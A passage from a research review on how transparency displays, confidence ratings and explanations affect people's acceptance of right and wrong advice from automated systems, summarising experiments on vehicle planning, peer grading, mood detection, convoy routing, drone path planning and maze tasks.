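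In each case, participants accepted more right advice but did not become detectably better at rejecting wrong advice. Part of the 2023 increase in accepting right advice may reflect better judgements of the Recommender's information, because participants also had to judge correctly whether that information was accurate.

In the 2024 experiment, the fullest display raised overall accuracy from about 82% to 86.5% among participants without confidence ratings. Out of 100 missions, they accepted about four more of the 75 correct recommendations and rejected the same number of wrong ones, 18 of 25. They did better than the 75% they would have achieved by accepting every recommendation, unlike the people who judged used-car prices.

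Their sensitivity rose from 1.79 to 2.18, so they became better at telling right advice from wrong. But their response bias also moved from −0.23 to −0.40, towards accepting advice. The signal detection formulas imply that the rise in sensitivity alone would have led them to reject about 6 percentage points more of the wrong advice, but the shift in bias cancelled out this gain.

Whether that was a mistake depends on the costs. On the assumptions of signal detection theory, the best response bias is

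c = ln(kq ÷ p) ÷ d′

where p is the proportion of advice that is right, q is the proportion that is wrong, and k is how many times worse it is to accept wrong advice than to reject right advice. If the two errors are equally bad, the best bias with the fullest display was about −0.50. Participants had therefore moved closer to it. If accepting wrong advice is three times as bad, the best value is zero, and they had moved further away. A greater tendency to agree can thus be an improvement in one job and a hazard in another.

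Reliability also mattered in Gegoff and colleagues' 2023 experiment, where participants with the fullest display rejected 76% of wrong advice from the less reliable Recommender but only 65% from the more reliable one. It makes sense to check a system less if it is seldom wrong, but people are then more likely to accept its rare errors. The researchers could not tell whether participants had ignored the extra information or had looked at it without understanding it, and they recommend using eye tracking to find out.

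The fullest display did protect against the opposite error, rejecting correct advice. With the middle display, participants used correct advice less when the Recommender was less reliable, but with the fullest display, reliability made no significant difference. People who can see that a particular calculation is correct have less need to judge it by the system's past mistakes.

### Why confidence ratings made no overall difference

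About half the participants in the 2024 experiment also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the ratings were accurate. The ratings had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, even though they seem to be what a user would need to decide when to check.

When the Recommender's advice was rated "highly confident" rather than "somewhat confident", participants accepted right advice more often (91% rather than 87%) but rejected wrong advice less often (64% rather than 74%). They also decided about 1.7 seconds faster. The ratings changed how willing participants were to accept advice but hardly changed their sensitivity, or ability to tell right advice from wrong. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft suggest that the effects of the two ratings cancelled each other out.

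Another possible reason is that participants responded almost ideally to the 60% ratings but made too little use of the 90% ratings. If both errors are equally bad, the formula for the best response bias gives about −0.22 for the 60% ratings and −1.22 for the 90% ratings. Participants averaged −0.23 and −0.53. They were right on about 88% of high-confidence missions, but would have been right on 90% if they had accepted every recommendation.

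Confidence information may be more useful when a low rating means that the advice is probably wrong. The researchers contrast their results with a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots used an aid for dealing with ice on an aircraft. Its high-confidence advice was right 89% of the time, and its low-confidence advice only 25% of the time. Pilots who saw the confidence information were less likely to follow wrong advice. Many rejected all low-confidence advice, a crude rule that worked well because so little of that advice was right, but would have failed if 60% of it had been.

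### Extra information without a recommendation

Some researchers argue that systems should give people information and let them decide, because recommendations discourage them from studying the evidence. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) with 142 students and the same vehicle task. Each participant saw either no extra information, a medium amount or a large amount, and completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. The recommendations were right 82.5% of the time.

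Participants chose the better vehicle on 89% of missions with recommendations and 85% without. When they had a recommendation, those who also saw extra information were more accurate. Without a recommendation, the extra information had no detectable effect on accuracy, but it made them slower and increased their reported workload.

This contradicts the idea that information works best alone, but it is not strong evidence that information helps only alongside a recommendation. The researchers had planned to compare the groups separately with and without recommendations, and only one comparison was significant. The benefit did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.28), so the true benefit could be similar in both.

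The results slightly supported the concern about recommendations. Participants judged correctly whether the extra information was accurate on 94% of missions without a recommendation and 93% with one. The difference was statistically significant but too small to matter much in this task. A recommendation may also make the information easier to use, since it gives the user a specific conclusion to test.

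### Letting users ask for more

If people overlook information that is always on the screen, they might pay more attention to information they have requested. In the 2025 experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, participants could choose the fuller display for each mission. They chose it on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, though it added no waiting time. Some participants never chose it. In the first experiment, participants tended to choose it for missions they considered difficult, much as the pilots searched for alternatives when the estimate was poor.

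Choosing did not make people better at using the advice. The fuller display also did not significantly improve sensitivity in either experiment when participants had no choice, so choice may have had little benefit to add to. Participants were also still improving with practice. In the last of the second experiment's three blocks, those who used the fuller display had higher sensitivity than those who used the sparse display.

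Higher stakes might encourage more checking, but the evidence is mixed. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* describes a similar task in which participants could check advice with a calculator and stood to lose more money on some missions. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, raising the stakes this way led people to check more and reject more wrong advice. In their own first experiment, doing so changed neither how often people chose the fuller display nor how well they used the advice.

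In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants whose trust was inappropriate received a message telling them to take their time and check the display. The fuller display improved their use of the advice, but the message did not.

### What reviews of the evidence have found

*Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens, which found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. By a common convention, a large effect is about 0.8 of a standard deviation and a medium one about 0.5. The analysis covered both normal operation and automation failures. It also found that transparency made people depend more on automation.

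Rajabiyazdi reports a less favourable result in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, which analysed ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may still have an effect, since ten varied studies may be too few to estimate the average precisely. The studies that Sargent and colleagues reviewed counted quite different things as transparency, including raw data, confidence ratings and instruction in how an algorithm works. A single average for all of these would be of limited use to someone designing a particular display.

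Higher accuracy may only mean that people accepted more advice of every kind, as with explanation A in the earlier example, so a review needs to separate right advice from wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues did this when they pooled six experiments with the vehicle task, including their own two disappointing ones. The fullest display increased acceptance of right advice, sensitivity and the tendency to agree, but did not significantly improve rejection of wrong advice. It also made decisions faster and increased trust.

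One research group ran all six experiments, using novices on the same simplified task. Other studies had different results. The air traffic controllers in the MAHALO simulations did not respond more favourably to advice when they saw more detail, and in a 2021 vehicle experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, greater transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

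## When more information confuses users or lowers trust

In most of the experiments with flight planners and uninhabited vehicles, people trusted a system more when they saw more of its workings. Other researchers have found that a little information raised trust and a little more lowered it again, or that added detail led people to make mistakes. A designer needs to know why, because cutting information helps when a display gives users more than they can take in, but only hides the problem when the display has exposed a real weakness in the system.

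### Three messages about a grade

In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec reports a 2016 field experiment with 103 students on a large online course. The students marked their own essays and one another's. Software combined the classmates' marks into a grade, correcting for markers who were harsh, lenient or unreliable.

The idea came from a university class in which each teaching assistant had marked a different group of students. Those with harsh markers complained, and the instructor calmed them by promising a statistical correction. When the instructor then announced both the original and the corrected grades, the students were upset again. Kizilcec recreated these stages by assigning the online students at random to one of three messages:

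- Grade only. The message described the grade as the one the student had received from their peers (39 students).
- Procedure. The message added that a statistical procedure had adjusted the grade for the markers' bias and accuracy (34 students).
- Procedure and raw marks. Students also saw each classmate's mark and how the software had adjusted it (30 students).

Students then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6, and counted a student's expectations as violated if the mark they gave themselves was more than two points above the grade they received.

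| Message | Trust when the grade was lower than expected | Trust when the grade was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Procedure and raw marks | 2.77 | 3.89 |

When students saw only their grade, disappointed students trusted the grading less than other students. Explaining the grading procedure closed this gap, but showing the raw marks reopened it. Kizilcec found that trust did not vary with transparency among students who received roughly the grade they expected. Even so, their average trust was about half a point lower with the explanation than with the grade alone, so the gap closed partly because they trusted the grading less.

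The published statistics imply that only about 20 disappointed students saw the grade alone and about 15 saw the raw marks, so each average could easily be off by 0.3 points. The overall pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but Kizilcec compared disappointed students with satisfied ones under each message and did not directly compare disappointed students who had seen different messages. The 0.70-point gain from explaining the procedure could therefore be chance. The 0.95-point fall with the raw marks is harder to dismiss as chance, though it rests on equally few people.

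All the measures were self-reported, and the trust score included students' understanding of the grading, so a confusing display would have lowered the score even if students thought the grades just as fair. The explanation of the procedure also described the adjustment favourably, as a correction for bias. Students might have found it just as reassuring if the correction had worked badly.

Kizilcec suggests that the raw marks either confused students or drew their attention from the procedure back to the disappointing grade. Students did rate their understanding lower with the raw marks than with the procedure alone. But Kizilcec points out that disappointed students may have said they did not understand the grading because that was easier than accepting the grade. Only a comprehension test could show whether they were confused.

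The raw marks may also have given some students grounds for complaint. Suppose three classmates gave an essay 9, 9 and 6, and the software calculated a grade of 7 because it rated the third marker the most reliable. A student who expected a 9 would learn that two of the three classmates had given the essay that mark.

### A mood meter that misread words

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, studied a program that judged the mood of a piece of writing. Users wrote at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience while a gauge moved between negative and positive. The program scored individual words from a list of 600 and combined the scores, so it ignored context. One version showed only the gauge, while the other also coloured each word by its score, which revealed nearly everything the program did.

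In interviews with 12 students, the colours reassured some and unsettled others. One student who had seen only the gauge thought the program was inaccurate. After seeing the colours, the student realised that the program had given a passage about a best friend's arrest positive points for the words "best friend", and became more forgiving. Another student had assumed that the program compared the numbers of positive and negative words, but the colours did not seem to fit that explanation.

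Springer and Whittaker then tested 41 people online, 23 with the gauge alone and 18 with coloured words. They measured the mismatch between how positive users thought their writing was and how positive they thought the program had judged it to be. With the gauge alone, users rated the program much less accurate when the mismatch was larger (a correlation of −0.90). With coloured words the correlation was only −0.18, which was not statistically significant. According to the researchers' regression,

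change in rated accuracy from adding coloured words = −1.41 + 1.06 × mismatch

When the program judged a user's mood perfectly, the colours lowered its accuracy rating by about 1.4 points. They made no difference when the program was off by 1.3 points, and they raised the rating by about 1.8 points when it was off by 3. An error of two points was the difference between "strongly negative" and "slightly negative".

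Springer and Whittaker conclude that transparency helps users who have no theory of how a system works but can undermine the confidence of those who have one. Some users who saw only the gauge guessed that it was responding to their typing speed. Coloured words would at least have shown them that the program was reading the text. But the colouring could also show users who were content with the overall result errors they would otherwise have missed. One wrote "I was not thrilled" and saw the program treat "thrilled" as very positive, though the user still thought it had done a good job overall.

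The evidence about users' theories comes from interviews and written comments. The regression measured only whether the program's judgement matched the user's, and the two can match even when the user has no idea how the program works.

### Reasons for a detour, and the age of the information

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested whether extra information leads people to accept bad advice, which neither of these studies shows. They ran two experiments, each with 60 participants, who guided a simulated military convoy while watching camera feeds for threats and answering messages. Over three missions, a software agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 detours around possible hazards, six of them wrong. A detour could be wrong because the hazard had cleared, which participants could learn from their commander's messages. They always had enough information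 to choose correctly without RoboLeader.

One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw the reason for it, and a third saw both, along with how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the information (one, four or six, for example).

| | Recommendation only | Reason added | Reason and age of information added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 (54%) | 1.14 (19%) | 2.65 (44%) |
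| First experiment: right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 0.85 (7%) | 1.10 (9%) | 0.75 (6%) |
| Second experiment: wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 1.00 (17%) | 0.90 (15%) | 1.50 (25%) |
| Second experiment: right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 3.75 (31%) | 3.80 (32%) | 3.10 (26%) |

In the first experiment, people who were given reasons accepted wrong suggestions about two thirds less often, and right ones almost as often as before. Sensitivity, calculated from the group averages with the formula used earlier, rose from about 1.4 to 2.2. This was better than in the vehicle experiments, where the fullest displays did little to help people reject wrong advice. Adding the age of the information undid more than half of the improvement in rejecting wrong advice.

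Wright and colleagues call uncritical acceptance "complacency", and they think the reports' ages encouraged it because participants did not know how to interpret them. A six-hour-old report of fog might mean that the fog has probably lifted, or that nobody has looked since. RoboLeader's message gave the age without indicating how much it should reduce confidence. Participants who could not decide may have deferred to the recommendation.

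This is an inference, because the researchers did not report how participants interpreted the ages. Some participants evidently coped well with the ages, since six of the 12 people who made all 18 decisions correctly were in the group that saw them. The instructions may also have encouraged acceptance. The researchers told participants that the detour was at least as safe as the original route, so an unnecessary detour may have seemed harmless.

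In the second experiment, the map also showed possible hazards on the detour. RoboLeader's reasons were much longer, listing each hazard and how much weight it carried. Neither giving these reasons nor showing the age of the information made a significant difference to the number of wrong suggestions participants accepted. Participants were warier of all advice and rejected nearly a third of the right suggestions. They made the correct decision about 74% of the time, compared with 78% to 87% in the first experiment. The tasks differed too much for a strict comparison, but more information about the roads did not guarantee better decisions.

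### Six levels of a route-planning algorithm

Zou (2025), in *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, measured whether people understood what they saw. The thesis concerns software that plans routes for drones, and it divides the information about a route-planning algorithm into six levels:

| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 0 | The final route |
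| 1 | The area the algorithm may search |
| 2 | The grid or sample points it uses to divide up that area |
| 3 | The points it explored |
| 4 | The branching tree of partial routes it built |
| 5 | An animation of the search |

Forty university staff and students without specialist knowledge worked through levels 1 to 5. They added and removed obstacles, watched the route change, and answered the same eight questions at each level. Half studied Theta*, an algorithm that searches a grid and always finds the same route on the same map. The others studied Informed RRT*, which tries points at random.

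Understanding improved with more detail. Between levels 1 and 5, correct answers rose from 32% to 54% for Theta* and from 47% to 63% for Informed RRT*. Practice may explain some of this improvement, because everyone saw the levels in the same order. Confidence also rose, for both right and wrong answers. At level 5, the people who had studied Theta* were 75% confident on average but right only 54% of the time.

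On some questions, accuracy fell at first as people saw more information, then rose. At level 1, 12 of the 20 people studying Informed RRT* correctly answered a question about its search tree. Only 7 did at level 3, when they could see the explored points but not the tree. The number rose to 15 when the tree appeared and to 17 with the animation. Zou concludes that users can end up more confused than before if an algorithm defies their expectations and the added information does not explain why. For people unfamiliar with an algorithm, a partial view may be worse than a minimal or complete one.

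### "Why this rather than that?"

A system can give fewer reasons without choosing them arbitrarily if it can identify the alternative the user has in mind. A contrastive explanation answers the question "why did you do this rather than that?" and omits anything irrelevant to that choice. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) developed a way to generate such explanations for software agents that act on explicit beliefs, goals and preferences.

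One of the paper's examples is an agent that fetches its own staff card so that it can get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation of why it fetched the card has six parts:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had a card of its own.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann, a colleague with a coffee machine, was not in her office.
- It preferred using its own card to borrowing one.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

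Only two of these explain why the agent did not borrow a colleague's card: it had its own card, and it preferred to use that one. The rest would have been the same whether or not it borrowed a card.

Winikoff tested the two kinds of explanation online, analysing answers from 104 people. They read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three situations each, and received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Median trust with contrastive explanations was 3.5 out of 5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone. It was about half a point lower with full explanations for each system, a statistically significant difference.

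Median trust was also lower with full explanations than with none, but not significantly. The stronger evidence against full explanations comes from a separate question about whether the system had done what it should. In two of the six situations, people with full explanations were significantly less sure of this than people with no explanation. Contrastive explanations had no significant advantage over no explanation, so the experiment mainly supports using them in place of full ones.

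When participants compared both kinds of explanation at the end, they preferred the contrastive one in two situations and the full one in two others. The last two were also the situations where full explanations had reduced confidence that the system had acted correctly. Asking users which explanation they like is therefore a poor way to find out how it affects them.

A contrastive explanation can also compare the action with the wrong alternative. In one situation, the robot explained why it had turned the pancake with a spatula rather than tossing it. Someone who wondered why it had turned the pancake at that moment would not have found out, because the explanation didn't mention that the pancake was ready. Winikoff suggests letting users state the alternative themselves.

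### Telling the causes apart

At least four causes could produce results like these:

- Overload. Users have more to take in than they can manage. Workload or decision times should rise, and longer messages should do more harm.
- Attention to flaws. The detail exposes errors that users would otherwise have missed. Users should become more critical, especially of systems that had seemed to work well.
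- Information that users cannot interpret. They should make mistakes about the unclear item in particular, and an account of its meaning should help.
- An answer to a question the user did not ask. Detail should do most harm when nothing has surprised the user, or when it addresses something other than what puzzled them.

Overload does not explain the convoy results well. The ages added only a few words to each message and did not significantly raise overall workload or slow decisions. Participants who saw the ages reported less time pressure and frustration than those who saw reasons alone. The much longer messages in the second experiment did not cause a larger rise in errors. However, the simulation paused while participants decided, which protected them from the overload that a dispatcher might face in an emergency.

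Winikoff suspects that full explanations did badly because they were too long or complex. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the contrastive explanations were both shorter and more focused. A better test would include short explanations that compare the action with an alternative the user had not considered. If these also raised trust, brevity would probably explain the effect.

The attention-to-flaws explanation fits the mood meter best, because users pointed to the words it had misread. It does not fit the convoy experiments, because people preoccupied with flaws should have rejected more suggestions, but participants who saw the ages accepted more.

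The Delft study provides the strongest evidence that people misread unclear information. When the search tree appeared, the number of people who correctly answered the question about Theta*'s tree rose from 12 to 18 out of 20, but the number who correctly answered a question about the points the algorithm searches fell from 6 to 1. If the tree had overloaded people, both kinds of answer should have got worse. Zou attributes the fall to the display drawing each point as a grid cell, which led people to think that it stood for a whole region. A different drawing might have prevented the mistake without removing any information.

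Springer and Whittaker favour the idea that an explanation can answer a question users had not asked, which may make them suspect a problem when everything had seemed to be going well. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in conversation expect to be told as much as they need and no more. They also cite the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, whose experimenters exasperated people by demanding that they clarify ordinary remarks. One answered "How are you?" by asking whether this meant health, money, school work or peace of mind.

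The mood meter results are consistent with this, since the colours lowered ratings only when the program's judgement was close to the user's own. But the colours also revealed errors to those users, which could explain the lower ratings instead. If ratings still fell when these users saw a breakdown without errors, the likely reason would be the unwanted explanation itself.

Later parts of Zou's thesis provide better support. Air traffic controllers and drone experts valued information about an algorithm's inner workings more when automatic routing failed than when it worked normally. In simulations, operators typically looked for more information after a failure, including details of how the algorithm worked.

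Kizilcec's results are hard to explain as a case of answering a question students had not asked. The students whose trust was lower with the raw marks were the disappointed ones, who had the most reason to want an explanation. They may have wanted to know whether the grade was fair, which a list of marks and adjustments does not establish. Confusion and a renewed focus on the grade remain the more plausible causes of their lower trust.

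### Whether the system deserved more trust

Lower trust is a problem only if the system deserved more. In the first convoy experiment, the group that saw reasons without ages gave RoboLeader the lowest average trust score, 54.4 on a scale from 12 to 84, compared with 58.6 from the group that saw only recommendations and 61.6 from the group that also saw the ages. The group with the lowest trust accepted the fewest wrong suggestions and made the most correct decisions. RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, so some distrust was sensible. Choosing the display with the highest trust score would have led people to accept more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the display with the lowest.

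The mood meter did not deserve much trust either. In tests on other people's writing, its error was equivalent to about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and it accounted for only a quarter of the variation in mood. Users who began to doubt it after seeing how it handled "not thrilled" had learned something true about it. Springer and Whittaker suggest colouring only the words that the program can interpret with high confidence in any context. This might raise users' opinion of the program, but it could also hide the errors that would help them see when to doubt it. The researchers accept that users' false ideas about a system need correcting, and that a display must draw attention to errors where they have serious consequences.

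There was more reason to trust the grading software. Kizilcec cites earlier research in which similar adjustments made peer grades 30% more accurate. Disappointed students who saw the raw marks may therefore have trusted the software too little. But the experiment did not compare their grades with an instructor's, so it cannot show which of these students had a legitimate complaint.

Winikoff treats the robot and the drone as trustworthy, so the loss of confidence after full explanations is a real drawback. But because the experiment did not test the explanations on systems that had acted wrongly, it is unclear whether contrastive explanations would have raised trust in those too. They might have, because an explanation can leave out the fault. If the robot had wrongly judged the pancake to be ready, explaining why it used a spatula would not have revealed the mistake.

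## Why explanations can persuade users to accept wrong advice

An explanation that leaves out a system's mistake can make the wrong advice more convincing. This effect depends largely on whether the user checks the explanation as evidence or takes it as a sign that the system is competent.

Suppose a system reports a tumour and marks its location on the scan. One doctor examines the marked area, sees healthy tissue and rejects the diagnosis. Another is impressed that the system can point to an exact location, and accepts the diagnosis without looking closely.

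The second doctor's reaction would be sensible with a colleague, because someone who can give reasons for a diagnosis has probably thought about it. But software can produce an explanation for every output, right or wrong. A doctor who is convinced just because a mark is present will be convinced by wrong diagnoses as often as by right ones, so by the likelihood calculation given earlier, the mark's presence is not evidence that the diagnosis is right.

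Users are more likely to react like the second doctor if checking takes a lot of effort, if they lack the knowledge or time to do it, or if the explanation is so fluent that they see no need to check.

### More agreement with right and wrong advice

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI was more accurate than the people it advised in early studies that seemed to show explanations improved decisions. Anything that made people agree with the AI more would therefore have helped. In one study of detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 51% accurate on their own and 75% accurate with the AI's help, but the AI alone was 87% accurate.

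Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI systems that were about as accurate as their participants. Some participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, with an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 law-school admission questions with an AI that was right 65% of the time. In each task, some participants saw only the recommendation and a confidence score, while others also saw an explanation. The explanation highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a short argument for the recommended answer to a law question. Each group had about 100 people.

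People who saw only the recommendation and the score did better than people or the AI working alone. On beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for unaided people and 84% for the AI. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the recommended answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong.

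The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on these reviews themselves. Participants learned the right answer after each review, so a few obvious mistakes may have taught them to be wary. This fits the idea that knowledge protects users from wrong advice, although the tasks differed in other ways too.

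Cohen and colleagues found a similar problem with visual puzzles. Their 27 participants' accuracy rose to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer. They then saw an explanation, either a written rationale or a heatmap of the parts of the puzzle that had influenced the AI. Accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

In a second puzzle experiment, with 20 people in each group, those who read written rationales accepted 84.2% of the AI's right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. People who saw the probability the AI gave to each possible answer corrected 37.5% of the wrong ones. The differences between groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), so this is only weak evidence that the rationales made errors harder to notice. It is consistent with Hunsicker and colleagues' recruitment experiment, in which people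 stayed closer to wrong scores when they saw explanatory charts.

Medical training may not remove the risk. Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023), in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, studied 41 medical practitioners who often used decision-support systems. As Lu describes in *Clinical decision support*, a catalogue entry on the study, practitioners used a realistic mock-up to confirm or reject prescriptions. The tool showed the patient's profile and the AI's recommendation, which was sometimes wrong. The researchers compared four types of explanation:

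- Local: why the AI made this recommendation, such as the patient's poor kidney function.
- Example-based: similar cases and what happened in them.
- Counterfactual: what would have changed the recommendation, such as a lower dose.
- Global: how the AI works in general, such as which factors usually matter most.

Practitioners found two of the four explanation types easier to understand than the others. They also judged explanations partly by whether the display suited the constraints of their job. But Naiseh and colleagues concluded that explanations in general can introduce overreliance, so choosing a clearer type is not enough to prevent it. Because the study relied on self-reported trust, it is better evidence of what practitioners found helpful than of what helped them catch errors.

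*Clinicians' Voice* (2024), a later paper on explanations in healthcare, reports that practitioners in interviews were also interested in global information about a tool. It compares them with pathologists who wanted to know what data a tool had been trained on and how cautious its decisions were. A clinician could use such information to judge when to be suspicious. For example, a tool trained only on adults' records deserves less trust when the patient is a child, however good its explanations look.

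### Trust and responsibility

If users take explanations as a sign of competence, explanations should increase their trust in a system, and trust should make them more likely to accept its advice. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested this idea in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026). They also tested whether users who can follow an AI's reasoning hold it more responsible for the result, and so check less carefully themselves.

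In an online experiment, 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, and could change their answer after seeing an AI's recommendation. About half also saw how much each of the car's features had influenced the recommendation. The AI was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that it would be right only half the time.

They counted two kinds of change:

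- A helpful consultation, in which the participant abandons a wrong answer for the AI's right one.
- A harmful consultation, in which the participant abandons a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

These are the same changes that Schemmer and colleagues measure, but given as totals rather than proportions. Participants averaged 0.60 helpful consultations and 1.00 harmful ones, so the AI's advice lowered their scores by about 0.4 correct answers out of 12. When there are only two possible answers, an AI that is right half the time does no better than chance. Anyone who did better than that on their own would get fewer answers right by following it, unless they could tell its good advice from its bad.

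After the last car, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. The researchers then estimated how perceived transparency related to each kind of consultation. The table gives their coefficients. The two indirect figures for helpful consultations are products of the published coefficients.

| Path from perceived transparency | Helpful consultations | Harmful consultations |
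|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.03 | −0.26 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Through holding the AI responsible | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Total | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful changes. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with more harmful changes. These indirect effects outweighed the direct one.

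Matschak and colleagues emphasise that the paths through trust and responsibility were significant only for harmful consultations. However, the total effects matter more for users, and these were almost identical for harmful and beneficial consultations. People who found the AI more transparent changed their answers more often, both for better and for worse, which looks like a general readiness to accept advice.

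The experiment is much weaker evidence that the explanations themselves caused harm. The researchers randomised only whether participants saw explanations. Participants who had followed the AI several times may have called it competent and responsible afterwards to make sense of that choice. Trust, responsibility and perceived transparency were also closely correlated, so their effects are hard to separate.

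Seeing explanations raised perceived transparency only modestly, and its correlation with harmful consultations was 0.105. With 200 participants, a correlation that small could easily arise by chance. The proposed mechanism, in which explanations increase trust and trust leads to error, is plausible, but the effect of explanations on trust was weak in this experiment.

### The cost of checking

People may have good reason not to check an explanation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that users choose between accepting the advice, solving the problem alone and using the explanation to check the advice. An explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier, and many explanations don't. A reader checking a written argument about a passage of text, for instance, may have to read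 the whole passage, which is most of the work of answering the question.

A simple rule captures the argument. Checking is worthwhile if

q × d × L > C

where q is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that checking would then lead to the right answer, L is the harm from accepting wrong advice, and C is the cost of checking. An explanation that is easy to check lowers C or raises d. An explanation that merely makes the system look competent lowers the user's estimate of q, so that checking seems less worthwhile although the risk is the same.

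Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their theory in five experiments with 731 people. In the main task, participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze, with the help of a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

| Maze | Form of explanation | Acceptance of wrong exits, compared with no explanation |
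|---|---|---|
| Small (10 × 10) | Path drawn on the maze | No difference |
| Medium (25 × 25) | Path drawn on the maze | No clear difference |
| Large (50 × 50) | Path drawn on the maze | Lower |
| All sizes | Path written as "left, up, right" and so on | No difference |
| Large (50 × 50) | Path drawn, turning blue after it crosses a wall | Lower, at 0% |

The drawn path helped only in large mazes, where finding the exit unaided was hard but checking the path was fairly easy. Written directions did not help, because participants had to trace every step themselves. The 0% result comes from only 15 people, but it suggests that people seldom accept advice they can plainly see is wrong.

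In another experiment, participants accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. By the rule above, a check that always led to the right exit would be worth an average of 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one.

People given written directions did not accept more wrong exits than people given no explanation, which is evidence against the idea that the mere presence of an explanation persuades users by signalling competence. However, the researchers deliberately avoided features known to increase trust, such as giving the AI a human personality, and a list of directions may not look very clever.

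The main limitation of the maze experiments is that the explanation always revealed the error. A real system with a faulty method may give an explanation that looks sound. The experiments therefore show that people will use a check that is easy and conclusive, but they don't show how often real explanations provide such a check.

Time pressure should discourage checking, since a dispatcher who spends a minute on one aircraft has a minute less for the others. The maze experiments did not vary the time available. The MUFASA controllers accepted more advice in heavy traffic, which fits this prediction, although they were not using explanations.

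### Why law questions differed from puzzles

Written explanations helped people with law questions in Cohen and colleagues' research but not with visual puzzles, perhaps because explanations of law questions are easier to check. An explanation of a law question is a verbal argument about a short text, so a reader can compare the two sentence by sentence. To check an explanation of a visual puzzle, the reader has to turn a verbal description of shapes back into a picture and test the supposed pattern on each row.

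As described earlier, people who read a language model's explanations of its answers to law questions accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones than people who saw only the answers. If the explanations had only made the AI seem competent, readers would have corrected fewer of its wrong answers. Even so, people with the best form of help left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

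Cohen and colleagues did not measure how hard the explanations were to check, so this account of the difference is a hypothesis. It also has to explain why Bansal and colleagues found that explanations of law questions made people worse at handling wrong advice. Yet when Cohen and colleagues reused expert-written explanations from that study, people who read them corrected 36.2% of wrong answers, more than people given no explanation but less than people given the language model's explanations.

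Differences in design may account for the conflict. Bansal and colleagues compared explanations with a display that already included a confidence score, while Cohen and colleagues compared them with the bare answer. The two studies also used different AI systems, which may have made different mistakes. Chance could account for some of the difference too, since Cohen and colleagues had only 20 people in each group. Their paper gives the same test statistic for error correction as for overall accuracy, probably by mistake, so the accuracy result is more reliable.

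### Reading the explanation or the evidence

Users can also check advice against the material behind it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict, then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw explanations of the verdicts, another saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

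Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, with no significant difference between the three groups. But 83% of those without explanations opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had them. Explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading without causing a detectable rise in overreliance.

Participants read far more than in earlier studies, in which people followed links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues attribute this partly to having the documents on the same screen, as we would expect if people check more when checking takes less effort. The task also encouraged reading, because the researchers gave participants five minutes per claim and asked them specifically whether to use the AI's verdict.

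The opposite relationships with trust cited earlier from the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also come from this study, which the thesis reprints. Trust correlated positively with reported use of the explanations (0.26) and negatively with reported use of the documents (−0.29). Both correlations are weak, and each accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in use.

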